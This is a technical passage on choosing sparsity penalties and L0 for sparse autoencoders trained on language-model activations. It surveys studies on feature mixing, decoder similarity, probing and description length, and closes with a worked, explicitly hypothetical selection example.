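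None of the three measures gave a clear answer on the MLP activations of a language model with 31 million parameters. No latents died, even in a dictionary of 102,400, the losses had no obvious peak, and the similarity between dictionaries of different widths never rose much above 0.4. The researchers suspected that they had trained on too little data, so these results don't show that the L1 coefficient has no correct value for this model.

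The synthetic features may also have been too independent. Replying to a reader, the researchers agreed that once the firing probabilities are known, the presence of one feature gives no information about whether another is present. Later experiments showed that correlations between features matter a great deal.

### Mixing below the true L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso study correlated features in *Sparse but Wrong*. They mostly use BatchTopK SAEs, so they can set L0 directly.

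Their smallest model has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is present on 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first.

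With a correlation of −0.4, the latents picked up a negative component instead, and without any correlation there was no mixing. In text, a negative component would mean that a latent for French poetry includes a bit of "not Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together. Lowering L0 further made the mixing worse, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

An example from the paper's appendix shows why mixing helps. Suppose an SAE can fire only one latent per sample. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of samples and together with feature 2 on another 40%, always at strength 1. The remaining 20% are empty. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 has a squared error of 0 on the first group and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.4 over all samples. A latent turned partly towards feature 2, in the direction (0.6, 0.4), has errors of 0.31 and 0.08, for an average of 0.15.

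The paper generalises this to any number of perpendicular features. For a TopK SAE with tied weights and no biases, if some samples contain more features than the number of latents the SAE can fire at once, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent would move away from it.

However, this proof doesn't fully explain the experiments. Without biases, the pull is always towards positive mixing, even between unrelated or negatively correlated features. The difference is probably due to the decoder bias in the experiments' SAEs, which can supply the average amount that inactive latents leave out. Mixing another feature into a latent then helps only if the missing amount of that feature is above or below average when the latent fires.

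A larger model has 50 features and a true L0 of 11. SAEs with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others combined several features. An earlier post on the same problem, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, suggests that when an SAE can fire more latents than necessary, it can reconstruct the data perfectly in several ways, and nothing makes it learn the correct one.

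### When the correct dictionary reconstructs worse

For the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. It had an MSE of 4.88, while the trained SAE with mixed latents had an MSE of 2.73 at the same L0, or 44% less. A wrong dictionary can have a lower MSE than the correct one even when the SAE is only slightly too sparse. In the earlier post, a model with 20 features has a true L0 of about 5, and at an L0 of 4 the wrong dictionary has an MSE of 0.42 and the correct one 0.53.

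This is a serious problem for using the frontier of L0 against MSE to judge SAEs. The mixed SAE has lower MSE than the correct one at every L0 below the true value. A training method that always found the true features would look worse than existing methods, and researchers would probably discard it.

The argument is weaker when the SAE's L0 is above the true L0. The correct dictionary can then reconstruct these synthetic samples perfectly, so wrong dictionaries can match it but not do better. How much the problem affects published frontiers therefore depends on whether their SAEs are sparser than the model's own features, which nobody knows for sure.

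Setting L0 correctly doesn't guarantee good latents either. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the target L0 matched the true value of 20, but only TopK recovered nearly all the true features, and only when every feature was equally common.

*SynthSAEBench* tests SAEs on a larger synthetic model, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. Some features are correlated, and others form hierarchies in which a child feature can occur only with its parent. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor explained variance. The choice of L0 also involved a trade-off between precision (avoiding false firings) and recall (catching every occurrence of a feature). This suggests that the best L0 depends partly on which kind of mistake matters more, even when the true L0 is known.

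### Approaching the true L0 from above

The order in which an SAE passes through values of L0 also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on the 50-feature model, for which the correct L0 is 11. One started at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2, and both moved steadily to 11 over 25,000 steps and stayed there for another 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

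Their explanation is that an SAE with too low an L0 learns mixtures that reconstruct better than the correct latents could at that sparsity. These mixtures form a local minimum that training can't easily leave when L0 rises. Too high an L0 creates no similar pressure towards particular mixtures.

The usual warm-up for L1 SAEs raises λ from zero, so the SAE also starts out denser than it ends up. Fine-tuning an existing SAE with a smaller λ to make it denser goes in the riskier direction, though these experiments used BatchTopK and nobody has shown the same effect for L1.

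*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* proposes a method that doesn't require knowing the true L0. It adds two reconstruction losses, one at an L0 that is too low and one at an L0 that is too high. With the right weighting, the method recovered all 20 features of the paper's toy model. But the weighting must also be tuned, and with a smaller weight some mixing remained.

### Looking for the true L0 in the decoder

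In a real language model, researchers can't compare latents with true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare latents with each other. If many latents include a component of the same feature, their directions should become more similar. The *decoder pairwise cosine similarity* is the average absolute similarity over all pairs of the *h* latents:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

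In the 50-feature model, this was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest at about that L0 when the researchers represented the features in only 40 dimensions, so that their directions overlapped.

To see what $c_{dec}$ can detect, suppose every latent contains a component of size γ from one shared feature and the latents are otherwise unrelated. The cosine similarity of any two latents is then about γ². In Gemma-2-2b's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, two random directions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. If γ is 0.3, $c_{dec}$ rises to about 0.09, more than five times the random level. If γ is 0.1, it is only about 10% above the random level.

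The measure barely changes when latents overlap only in isolated pairs. Suppose each latent in a dictionary of 32,768 has a similarity of 0.7 with exactly one other. Only 16,384 of the roughly 540 million pairs are affected, so $c_{dec}$ rises by about 0.1%. The measure can therefore reveal a common feature that leaks into many latents, but not a dictionary full of merged pairs.

### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

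Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at a range of L0 values on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, with three seeds at each L0, and compared $c_{dec}$ with sparse probing accuracy on more than 100 tasks.

On Llama, $c_{dec}$ had a clear minimum, as in the toy models. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range of higher L0, which contained its minimum. For both models, $c_{dec}$ began to rise sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and probing accuracy peaked at about that L0.

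In a separate sweep on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and about 250–300 for JumpReLU SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at probing when L0 was high, possibly because each latent has its own threshold.

The agreement with probing is the best evidence that these results apply to real models, but it has two weaknesses. In the toy models, the minimum of $c_{dec}$ marks the true L0, while the estimate for the language models relies on the bend, which is harder to define. Probing accuracy also measures usefulness for a particular set of labelled concepts, so a peak at 200 could reflect those tasks instead of the number of features the model represents.

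Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider $c_{dec}$ better for ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than for finding a precise optimum, because the minimum can be very broad. They acknowledge that it does not fully agree with probing, particularly at high L0, and that they tested only a few layers and assumed that features correspond to single directions. They recommend using it alongside other measures such as sparse probing, and think it is most valuable where no labelled tasks exist, as with models of biology or chemistry.

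They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise $c_{dec}$. This worked very well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because $c_{dec}$ varies very little near the best L0 and responds slowly when L0 changes.

*Sparse but Wrong* argues that most SAEs in use are too sparse. It estimates that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is around 200–250, while most of the open-source SAEs it surveys have an L0 below 100. But those SAEs cover various models, layers and widths. The best L0 depends on dictionary width, so an estimate for 32,768 latents on one model isn't a standard for all of them.

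### Two features under an L1 penalty

*Sparse but Wrong* trains only BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. An L1 penalty doesn't limit how many latents can fire, but it grows with their total activation, so the argument about running out of latents doesn't directly apply to L1 SAEs.

Suppose two features with perpendicular directions always occur together, each with strength *a*. If each has its own latent, both activations are too low by λ/2, and the loss is

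$$2\left(\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 + 2\lambda\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right) = 2\lambda a - \frac{\lambda^2}{2}$$

A single merged latent can point halfway between the two features. The activation has length √2*a* in that direction, so the loss is

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sqrt{2}\,a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right) = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda a - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}$$

The merged latent has the lower loss when λ is below 4(2 − √2)*a*, or about 2.34*a*. The separate latents only fire when λ is below 2*a*, so the merged latent has the lower loss at every coefficient where they fire. Lowering λ only shrinks the difference. With *a* = 1, the merged and separate losses are 1.16 and 1.5 at λ = 1, and 0.139 and 0.195 at λ = 0.1.

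Features that always occur together could reasonably count as one feature. But merging two features also lowers the loss when each sometimes occurs alone, if the dictionary has a spare latent. The SAE can then use one latent for each feature alone and a third for the pair. Lowering the coefficient λ weakens this incentive to merge, but in a wide dictionary no positive value removes it.

If there is no spare latent, the L1 penalty can still cause the kind of mixing seen in the five-feature model. Shrinkage leaves every active feature λ/2 too weak in the reconstruction, and the decoder bias can correct this only on average. Let *P*(2) be the share of tokens that contain feature 2, and *P*(2|1) the share among tokens that contain feature 1. With the best decoder bias, the average amount of feature 2 still missing when latent 1 fires is

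$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{P(2|1) - P(2)}{1 - P(2)}$$

This is positive if the features occur together more often than chance, so latent 1 can reduce the error by tilting towards feature 2. It is negative if they occur together less often than chance, and the latent tilts away. It is zero if they are independent, and the latent stays where it is.

Suppose two features each have strength 1 and are each present on half of all tokens. If training starts from the true directions with λ = 0.1, each learned direction tilts about 4° towards the other when the features' correlation is 0.4, and about 4° away when it is −0.4.

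In the BatchTopK toy models, mixing disappears when L0 reaches its true value, but under an L1 penalty it fades as λ falls and never quite disappears while λ is positive. A very small λ also does little to stop an SAE from using more latents than it needs. It therefore makes more sense to look for a good range of L1 coefficients than for a single correct one, which fits the tenfold range in the 2022 experiment.

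### Experiments with L1 on known features

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo et al., 2024) tested merging directly. The data have two pairs of features, similar to two colours and two shapes, and each sample contains one feature from each pair. A toy model stores all four features in two dimensions, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. L1 SAEs trained on these two-dimensional representations mostly learned the four combinations instead of the four features. Changing the coefficient or the learning rate didn't fix this.

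When 75% of the samples contained just one feature, more SAEs learned the true features, but many still didn't, and there was no consistent trend with the coefficient. The setup is an extreme case, since two features per set give only four combinations. The researchers expect SAEs to learn the true features when the sets are large and each combination is rare.

They also tried adding a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions, but it didn't help. The four combinations are the true directions rotated by 45°, so they are as far apart as the true directions are. For the same reason, $c_{dec}$ is 0.33 for both dictionaries and can't distinguish the wrong one from the right one.

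Whether a correct coefficient exists can also depend on the SAE's width. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses data from two overlapping clusters in 100 dimensions, for which the ideal SAE has one latent per cluster. SAEs with only two latents learned this solution for λ between about 1 and 3. Below that range, both latents often fired on almost every sample, and above it neither fired. With 1,000 latents, training favors a solution that uses far more than two of them, whatever the coefficient and even with unlimited data.

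A more recent experiment compares L1 SAEs at different sparsities. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, uses a toy model that compresses 32 inputs into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. He trained SAEs with 128 latents and counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring the sign:

| SAE | L0 | Squared error | Features recovered |
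|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, *k* = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

Among the L1 SAEs, the better an SAE reconstructs, the fewer features it recovers. The densest SAE recovers barely more than the 11% or so of features that 128 random directions in eight dimensions would recover by chance.

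Bal's results show that L1 SAEs do badly when L0 is far too high, but they don't test what happens when it is too low, so they don't establish that sparser is always better. Each of the 32 inputs is active 5% of the time, so on average 1.6 are active at once. Even the sparsest SAE fired more than twice that many latents.

Some recovered features are also less useful than you would expect from their scores. In a later rerun, two of the 22 features recovered by the TopK SAE almost perfectly matched latents that never fired when those features were present. Each of these two features points almost exactly opposite to another feature. A single latent matches both directions if the sign is ignored, but ReLU lets it fire for only one. Bal didn't run this check on the L1 SAEs.

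### Whether real activations have a true L0

Every synthetic experiment has a true L0 because the researchers decided what to count as a feature. For a language model, the true L0 may depend on how finely someone divides concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of the token "Canada", which might activate features for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If "country" always implies "place", it is unclear whether "place" should count as a fifth feature.

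Another difficulty is that feature strengths in a real activation might tail off gradually, whereas the features in the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* are either absent or clearly present. Suppose the strongest feature on a token has strength 10, the second 5, the third 3.3, and so on, with the *r*-th at 10/*r*. If their directions are perpendicular and each has its own latent, the number of features that exceed the threshold of λ/2 is 20/λ. That is 20 at λ = 1, 40 at λ = 0.5 and 200 at λ = 0.1, and none of these coefficients is more correct than the others. The smooth curves from real sweeps are consistent with a gradual decline in strength, but they are weak evidence for it.

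In the comments under *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a reader asked about a nearly infinite number of features that become steadily less important. The reply was that this mainly concerns dictionary width, and that hopefully only a few features are active on any given input. But the second point assumes a clear line between active and inactive features, which the example with 10/*r* doesn't have.

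Some of the evidence from Gemma also suggests that no single value is correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations onto the decoder directions, expecting a wider spread of values around zero when latents are mixed. On layer 12, the spread was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a separate group of very large projections appeared. They suspect that an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. If so, no single average L0 can be right for every latent, and neither can a single L1 coefficient, because it gives all latents the same threshold.

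Methods that choose L0 from the data don't establish whether there is a correct value. One such method, Top-AFA, assumes that features are nearly perpendicular and selects latents until their combined length is close to that of the input. In *ClasSAE* (2026), a Top-AFA SAE had an L0 of about 1,184, while the target for the other SAEs was about 380. Without known features, this doesn't show which L0 is closer to correct, and the Top-AFA result depends on that assumption about the features.

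*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets the more modest standard that an SAE trained repeatedly on the same distribution should learn nearly the same dictionary and latent activations each time. The paper treats this as a minimum requirement for some uses and does not claim that a stable SAE has found the process that generated the data. When Anders and colleagues varied the strengths of the paired features independently, their SAEs almost always learned the same merged pairs, so the result was stable but didn't match the features used to build the data.

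It is debatable whether those SAEs were wrong. A commenter on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* points out that if two features always occur together, the plane they span has infinitely many perpendicular bases, and the training data contain no information about which one the researchers chose.

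## Picking an operating point

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, or whether it has one. Researchers therefore choose the L1 coefficient using one of several rules, each based on a different assumption about what a good SAE looks like.

### A default coefficient and inspection

The easiest rule is to copy a coefficient that worked elsewhere and read some of the resulting latents. Templeton and colleagues used Anthropic's default, λ = 5, for all three of their SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. They did sweep the learning rate and kept the value with the lowest training loss.

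The same method can't choose λ because, as Anthropic warns, losses at different coefficients aren't comparable. The April 2024 runs on the one-layer model make the reason concrete. The table gives each run's loss at three coefficients, assuming a baseline error of 512:

| Run | Loss at λ = 2 | Loss at λ = 5 | Loss at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at λ = 2 | 50 | 102 | 188 |
| Trained at λ = 5 | 57 | 92 | 150 |
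| Trained at λ = 10 | 81 | 103 | 138 |

The loss can't be used to choose between the three runs. Their own losses (50, 92 and 138) are lowest at λ = 2 only because a small λ penalises the same activations less. If all three are scored at the coefficient used to train one of them, that run has the lowest loss, as it should if training went well. Anthropic therefore picks the coefficients whose latents are most useful in later analyses.

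Templeton and colleagues found that, at λ = 5, a lower loss tended to go with interpretable latents, a lower L0 and fewer dead latents. They had little confidence that 5 was the best value. The default of 5 transfers only to SAEs with the same normalisation and loss convention, and even then L0 varies between sites.

Inspection therefore has to catch the bad cases, which is unlikely if we read only the strongest examples. For each of four latents, Templeton's team had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the text matched the latent's description across about 1,000 activations. Strong activations matched well. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked at the weaker ones and concluded that only activations above roughly 0.3–0.4 on the plots' scale seemed trustworthy, a small fraction of the total. Inspecting a single SAE also can't show whether a nearby coefficient would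 have given better latents.

### A target band of L0

Burget contrasts the rule of thumb that L0 should be 20–100 for most models with the figure of under 300 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Joseph Bloom, one of the developers of SAELens, replied that he and others had been recommending that range but that it was debatable. He said the true L0 might be very high, or weakly active latents might contribute too little to do harm. The right value might also depend on the model's size or the length of the text. Bloom suggested removing weak latents after training to find out, and warned against "cargo-culting" the number.

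Neither source cites an experiment to support an L0 band of 20 to 100. The band is easy to apply, and someone can realistically read 50 latents for one token but not 500. But using it assumes L0 is comparable between SAEs with different widths, training lengths and evaluation texts, which it often isn't.

The band can also be too wide to settle the choice. All three of Anthropic's one-layer runs fall inside it, with L0 values from 20.1 to 99.6, although the sparsest has four times the reconstruction error of the densest. *Sparse but Wrong* estimates an L0 of 200–250 for one layer of Gemma-2-2b, which is outside the band, so an L0 above 100 isn't enough reason to reject an SAE.

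### A ceiling on the loss increase

A researcher can instead decide how much damage to the model's predictions is acceptable and take the sparsest SAE below that limit. This requires splicing each SAE into the model and measuring how much the loss increases. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses this increase as its main measure of accuracy for a large collection of SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, but doesn't set a limit on it.

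Explained variance isn't a reliable substitute for measuring how much an SAE damages the model's predictions. He et al. found that raising L0 from 80 to 160 in their SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models generally reduced this damage but had little effect on explained variance.

A single ceiling on the loss increase won't suit every site. In Gemma 2, SAEs on the residual stream consistently raised the loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, even though they left a similar share of variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because a single layer's output is only a small part of the residual stream. A ceiling that is reasonable for the residual stream could be too high to rule out a poor MLP SAE.

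The loss increase also depends on the text. Among the kinds of text tested, it was smallest on formulaic maths problems and largest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary debates. It makes sense to measure the loss increase on text similar to what the intended application will use.

The rule also favours the sparsest SAE that passes, and an SAE can pass by mixing correlated features.

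### Counting live latents

Cunningham and colleagues chose their coefficients partly by counting live latents. This takes little compute, since it only requires recording how often each latent fires. If latents start to die as λ rises, the count also suggests an upper limit for λ.

But the count is often uninformative. Latents can die even without a penalty, and almost none die in Anthropic's 2024 recipe. The rule also treats every live latent as useful, including duplicates and latents that have absorbed other features.

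The live latents in an SAE can be useful even when a high share of the others are dead. Templeton and colleagues found their Golden Gate Bridge latent in their largest SAE, where most latents were dead.

### Performance on the intended task

If the SAE has a specific use, the most direct rule is to try several SAEs for that use and keep the one that works best. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising front-page headlines.

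They first tried every Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Width made little difference, but SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, so they used the highest L0 available at each of three widths. Because the best L0 was the highest available, the experiment doesn't show where performance would peak. With the SAEs from *Sparse but Wrong* on two smaller models, performance peaked at an L0 of about 200.

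Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding SAE probes to a set of five standard methods slightly lowered average test performance across 113 tasks. They used validation data to choose a method for each task, and chose the SAE probe on 14. They had selected the SAEs partly on test results, which should have favoured the SAEs. Testing SAEs on a task can identify the best one without showing that the task needs an SAE, so the comparison should include a method without one.

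This rule also needs labelled data, with some held back for a final test. The SAE it selects may do badly on other tasks. For a quick first look, *SAEBench* lets users compare more than 200 existing SAEs on eight evaluations.

### Shortest description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each token, the sender has to transmit which latents are active and how strongly. With *J* latents and *B* bits for each activation's strength, the description length is at most about

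$$DL \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 J)$$

For an SAE on GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per activation, the description length is 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits per token, where 14.6 is the number of bits needed to identify each active latent. Sending the original 768 entries at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits.

A dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens is the other extreme, with an L0 of 1. The paper gives its description length as 13,993 bits, but this multiplies the two terms in the brackets, 7 and 1,999, instead of adding them. The formula gives 2,006 bits, only about 40% more than the ordinary SAE needs. The comparison also favors the ordinary SAE because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are meant to lose nothing.

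To apply the rule, a researcher chooses the largest acceptable error, trains SAEs of different widths and sparsities that meet it, and rounds each SAE's latent activations as coarsely as the error limit allows. The entropy of each latent's rounded values gives the average number of bits needed to send one value. The researcher adds up these entropies for each SAE and picks the SAE with the lowest total.

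Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The best-scoring SAE had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Wider, sparser SAEs learned something close to whole digits, while narrower, denser ones learned small fragments.

Minimizing description length can also discourage unnecessary latents. Suppose two features each occur on 10% of tokens. With one latent per feature, transmitting which are active takes 0.94 bits per token. An SAE could add a third latent that fires in place of the other two on tokens that contain both features, which always lowers L0. If the features are independent, the third latent raises the total to 0.95 bits. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, it lowers the total to 0.69 bits. Minimizing description length therefore favors a combined latent only when the combination is common enough.

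*Sparse but Wrong* objects that the method requires SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction and therefore can't choose L0 at a given width. For example, Anthropic's one-layer runs all have 131,072 latents, so with 7 bits per activation each active latent takes 24 bits, and the totals are 2,391, 928 and 482 bits. At a fixed width, the sparsest SAE always has the shortest description by this formula. Adding an error limit means choosing the sparsest SAE that meets it, which is the same as using a ceiling.

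Description length is more useful for choosing between widths. Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 predicts that 32 active latents out of 131,072 give the same error as about 18 out of 524,288. The first SAE needs 768 bits per token and the second needs 468, so the wider one is the better choice by this measure. But finding such matches requires sweeping width as well as sparsity, which Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge can take a lot of compute. They trained SAEs only on images of digits, so there is little evidence that choosing by description length finds good latents in language models.

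### Releasing several sparsities

A team that trains SAEs for other people can release several sparsities and let users choose. Lieberum and colleagues, who note that there is no consensus on how to measure SAE quality, swept the sparsity coefficient and released several SAEs for each combination of model, site, layer and width. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsities. To make this practical, they saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Their penalty is on L0, so their coefficients don't carry over to an L1 SAE.

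Later projects have also released collections of SAEs. He et al. offer SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B at two widths, with two L0 values for each width, and Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* belongs to a successor collection for the Gemma 3 models. A single SAE that works at many sparsity levels, like the one in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, could replace several SAEs in such a collection.

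Users sometimes choose an SAE for reasons other than quality. Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest L0 for most of their probes, but switched to an SAE with an L0 of 114 to test how well probes work on unfamiliar text. They chose this SAE because Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, already had descriptions of its latents. This is a sensible reason, but it means that people who publish descriptions of an SAE's latents partly decide which sparsity later researchers study.

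### A selection from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to detect complaints in customer messages and explain which latents the detector relies on. It trains seven SAEs with 16,384 latents on a model with 768-entry activations. Before looking at the results, it sets limits of 0.25 for the loss increase and 20% for dead latents. All the numbers here are made up:

| λ | L0 | Loss increase | Dead latents | Decoder similarity | Decision |
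|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 0.03 | 41% | 0.031 | Discard: dead latents |
| 1.6 | 172 | 0.05 | 6% | 0.030 | Keep |
| 2.5 | 95 | 0.08 | 2% | 0.030 | Keep |
| 4 | 52 | 0.13 | 2% | 0.031 | Keep |
| 6.3 | 28 | 0.21 | 5% | 0.043 | Discard: similarity |
| 10 | 15 | 0.34 | 12% | 0.058 | Discard: loss |
| 16 | 8 | 0.55 | 35% | 0.080 | Discard: loss and dead latents |

The two limits remove the runs at λ = 1, 10 and 16. Both limits are conventions. A loss increase of 0.25 raises perplexity by 28%, which may be fine for finding complaints but too much for other work. The run at λ = 1 might be worth repeating with a lower learning rate if the denser SAEs do best.

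Decoder similarity then removes λ = 6.3. Random directions in 768 dimensions have an average similarity of about 0.029, and the average between decoder directions jumps well above that between λ = 4 and λ = 6.3. The evidence for this check comes from BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, so for L1 SAEs it is only a reason to prefer the denser neighbouring runs. The three remaining runs are too close on this measure to rank.

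Next, someone reads examples of weak and strong activations for 50 random live latents from each remaining run, with the latents shuffled together and the run labels removed. The reader writes a description of each latent and uses it to predict where the latent fires in new text. The descriptions predict this successfully for 29 of the 50 latents at λ = 1.6, 34 at λ = 2.5 and 38 at λ = 4.

The difference between 34 and 38 is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, so it could easily be chance. Detecting a difference that small would take about 250 latents per run. The difference between 29 and 38 is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

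For each SAE, the team then trains a complaint detector on 16 latents and measures its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random complaint above a random non-complaint. The AUCs on validation data are 0.91, 0.92 and 0.87. A classifier trained directly on the model's activations gets 0.94, so the SAE is worth using only because the team wants to explain the detector.

λ = 2.5 is in front, and the last step is to retrain it and its neighbours with two new seeds each:

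| λ | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The new seeds reverse the order of the top two coefficients, but the difference is no larger than the variation between seeds. λ = 4 is clearly worse. The team chooses λ = 2.5 because it performs about as well as λ = 1.6 with 95 active latents per token instead of 172. They keep the SAE from the first seed, since picking the best of three would make the result look better than it is. They then run the detector once on test data not used in the selection.

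### How the purpose changes the choice

With different goals, the same sweep could lead to different choices:

| Purpose | Choice | What rests on evidence | What rests on practice or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing single latents | λ = 4 | Interpretability scores tend to rise as L0 falls | Stopping at an L0 of about 50 |
| Probing | λ = 2.5 | Very low L0 hurts probing on several models | Preferring the sparser of two similar runs |
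| Circuit analysis | λ = 1.6, or λ = 4 with error terms | Sparsity helps locate a behaviour but limits accuracy | The acceptable error and number of latents |

For describing single latents, λ = 4 did best in the reading test, but only narrowly. Someone who wants a latent that fires on every instance of a concept should still check for instances it misses.

Circuit analysis traces how parts of a model work together to produce a behaviour, often using SAEs at many layers at once. If the loss increases add up across layers, SAEs at 12 layers would raise the loss by 1.56 at λ = 4 and by 0.60 at λ = 1.6. But lowering λ from 4 to 1.6 would also raise the number of active latents to consider on a 20-token prompt from about 12,500 to 41,000. The loss increases may not simply add up, so the team should measure the combined increase.

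Cunningham and colleagues provide some direct evidence on this trade-off. They gave Pythia-410M sentences to complete with the name of the person receiving an object, then made a second version of each sentence with that name changed. They copied latent activations from the changed sentence into the original to try to make the model's predictions match those for the changed sentence. Sparse dictionaries needed fewer latents for this than principal component analysis, a standard way to find a dataset's main directions, needed components. A dictionary trained without a penalty had no such advantage. But with a larger coefficient, the predictions stayed further from the target no matter how many latents they copied. The test covers one task and 50 examples, so it supports avoiding both extremes but doesn't identify a particular L0.

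Another option, used by Marks and colleagues in their work on sparse feature circuits, is to add each SAE's reconstruction error back into the model and treat it as a separate part of the circuit. The reconstructions then do no damage, so the team could use a sparser SAE, such as the one at λ = 4. But Anthropic points out that even an SAE with no latents would produce a sparse circuit this way, made up entirely of uninterpretable error terms. Before settling on λ = 4, the team should check how much of the behaviour passes through the error terms.
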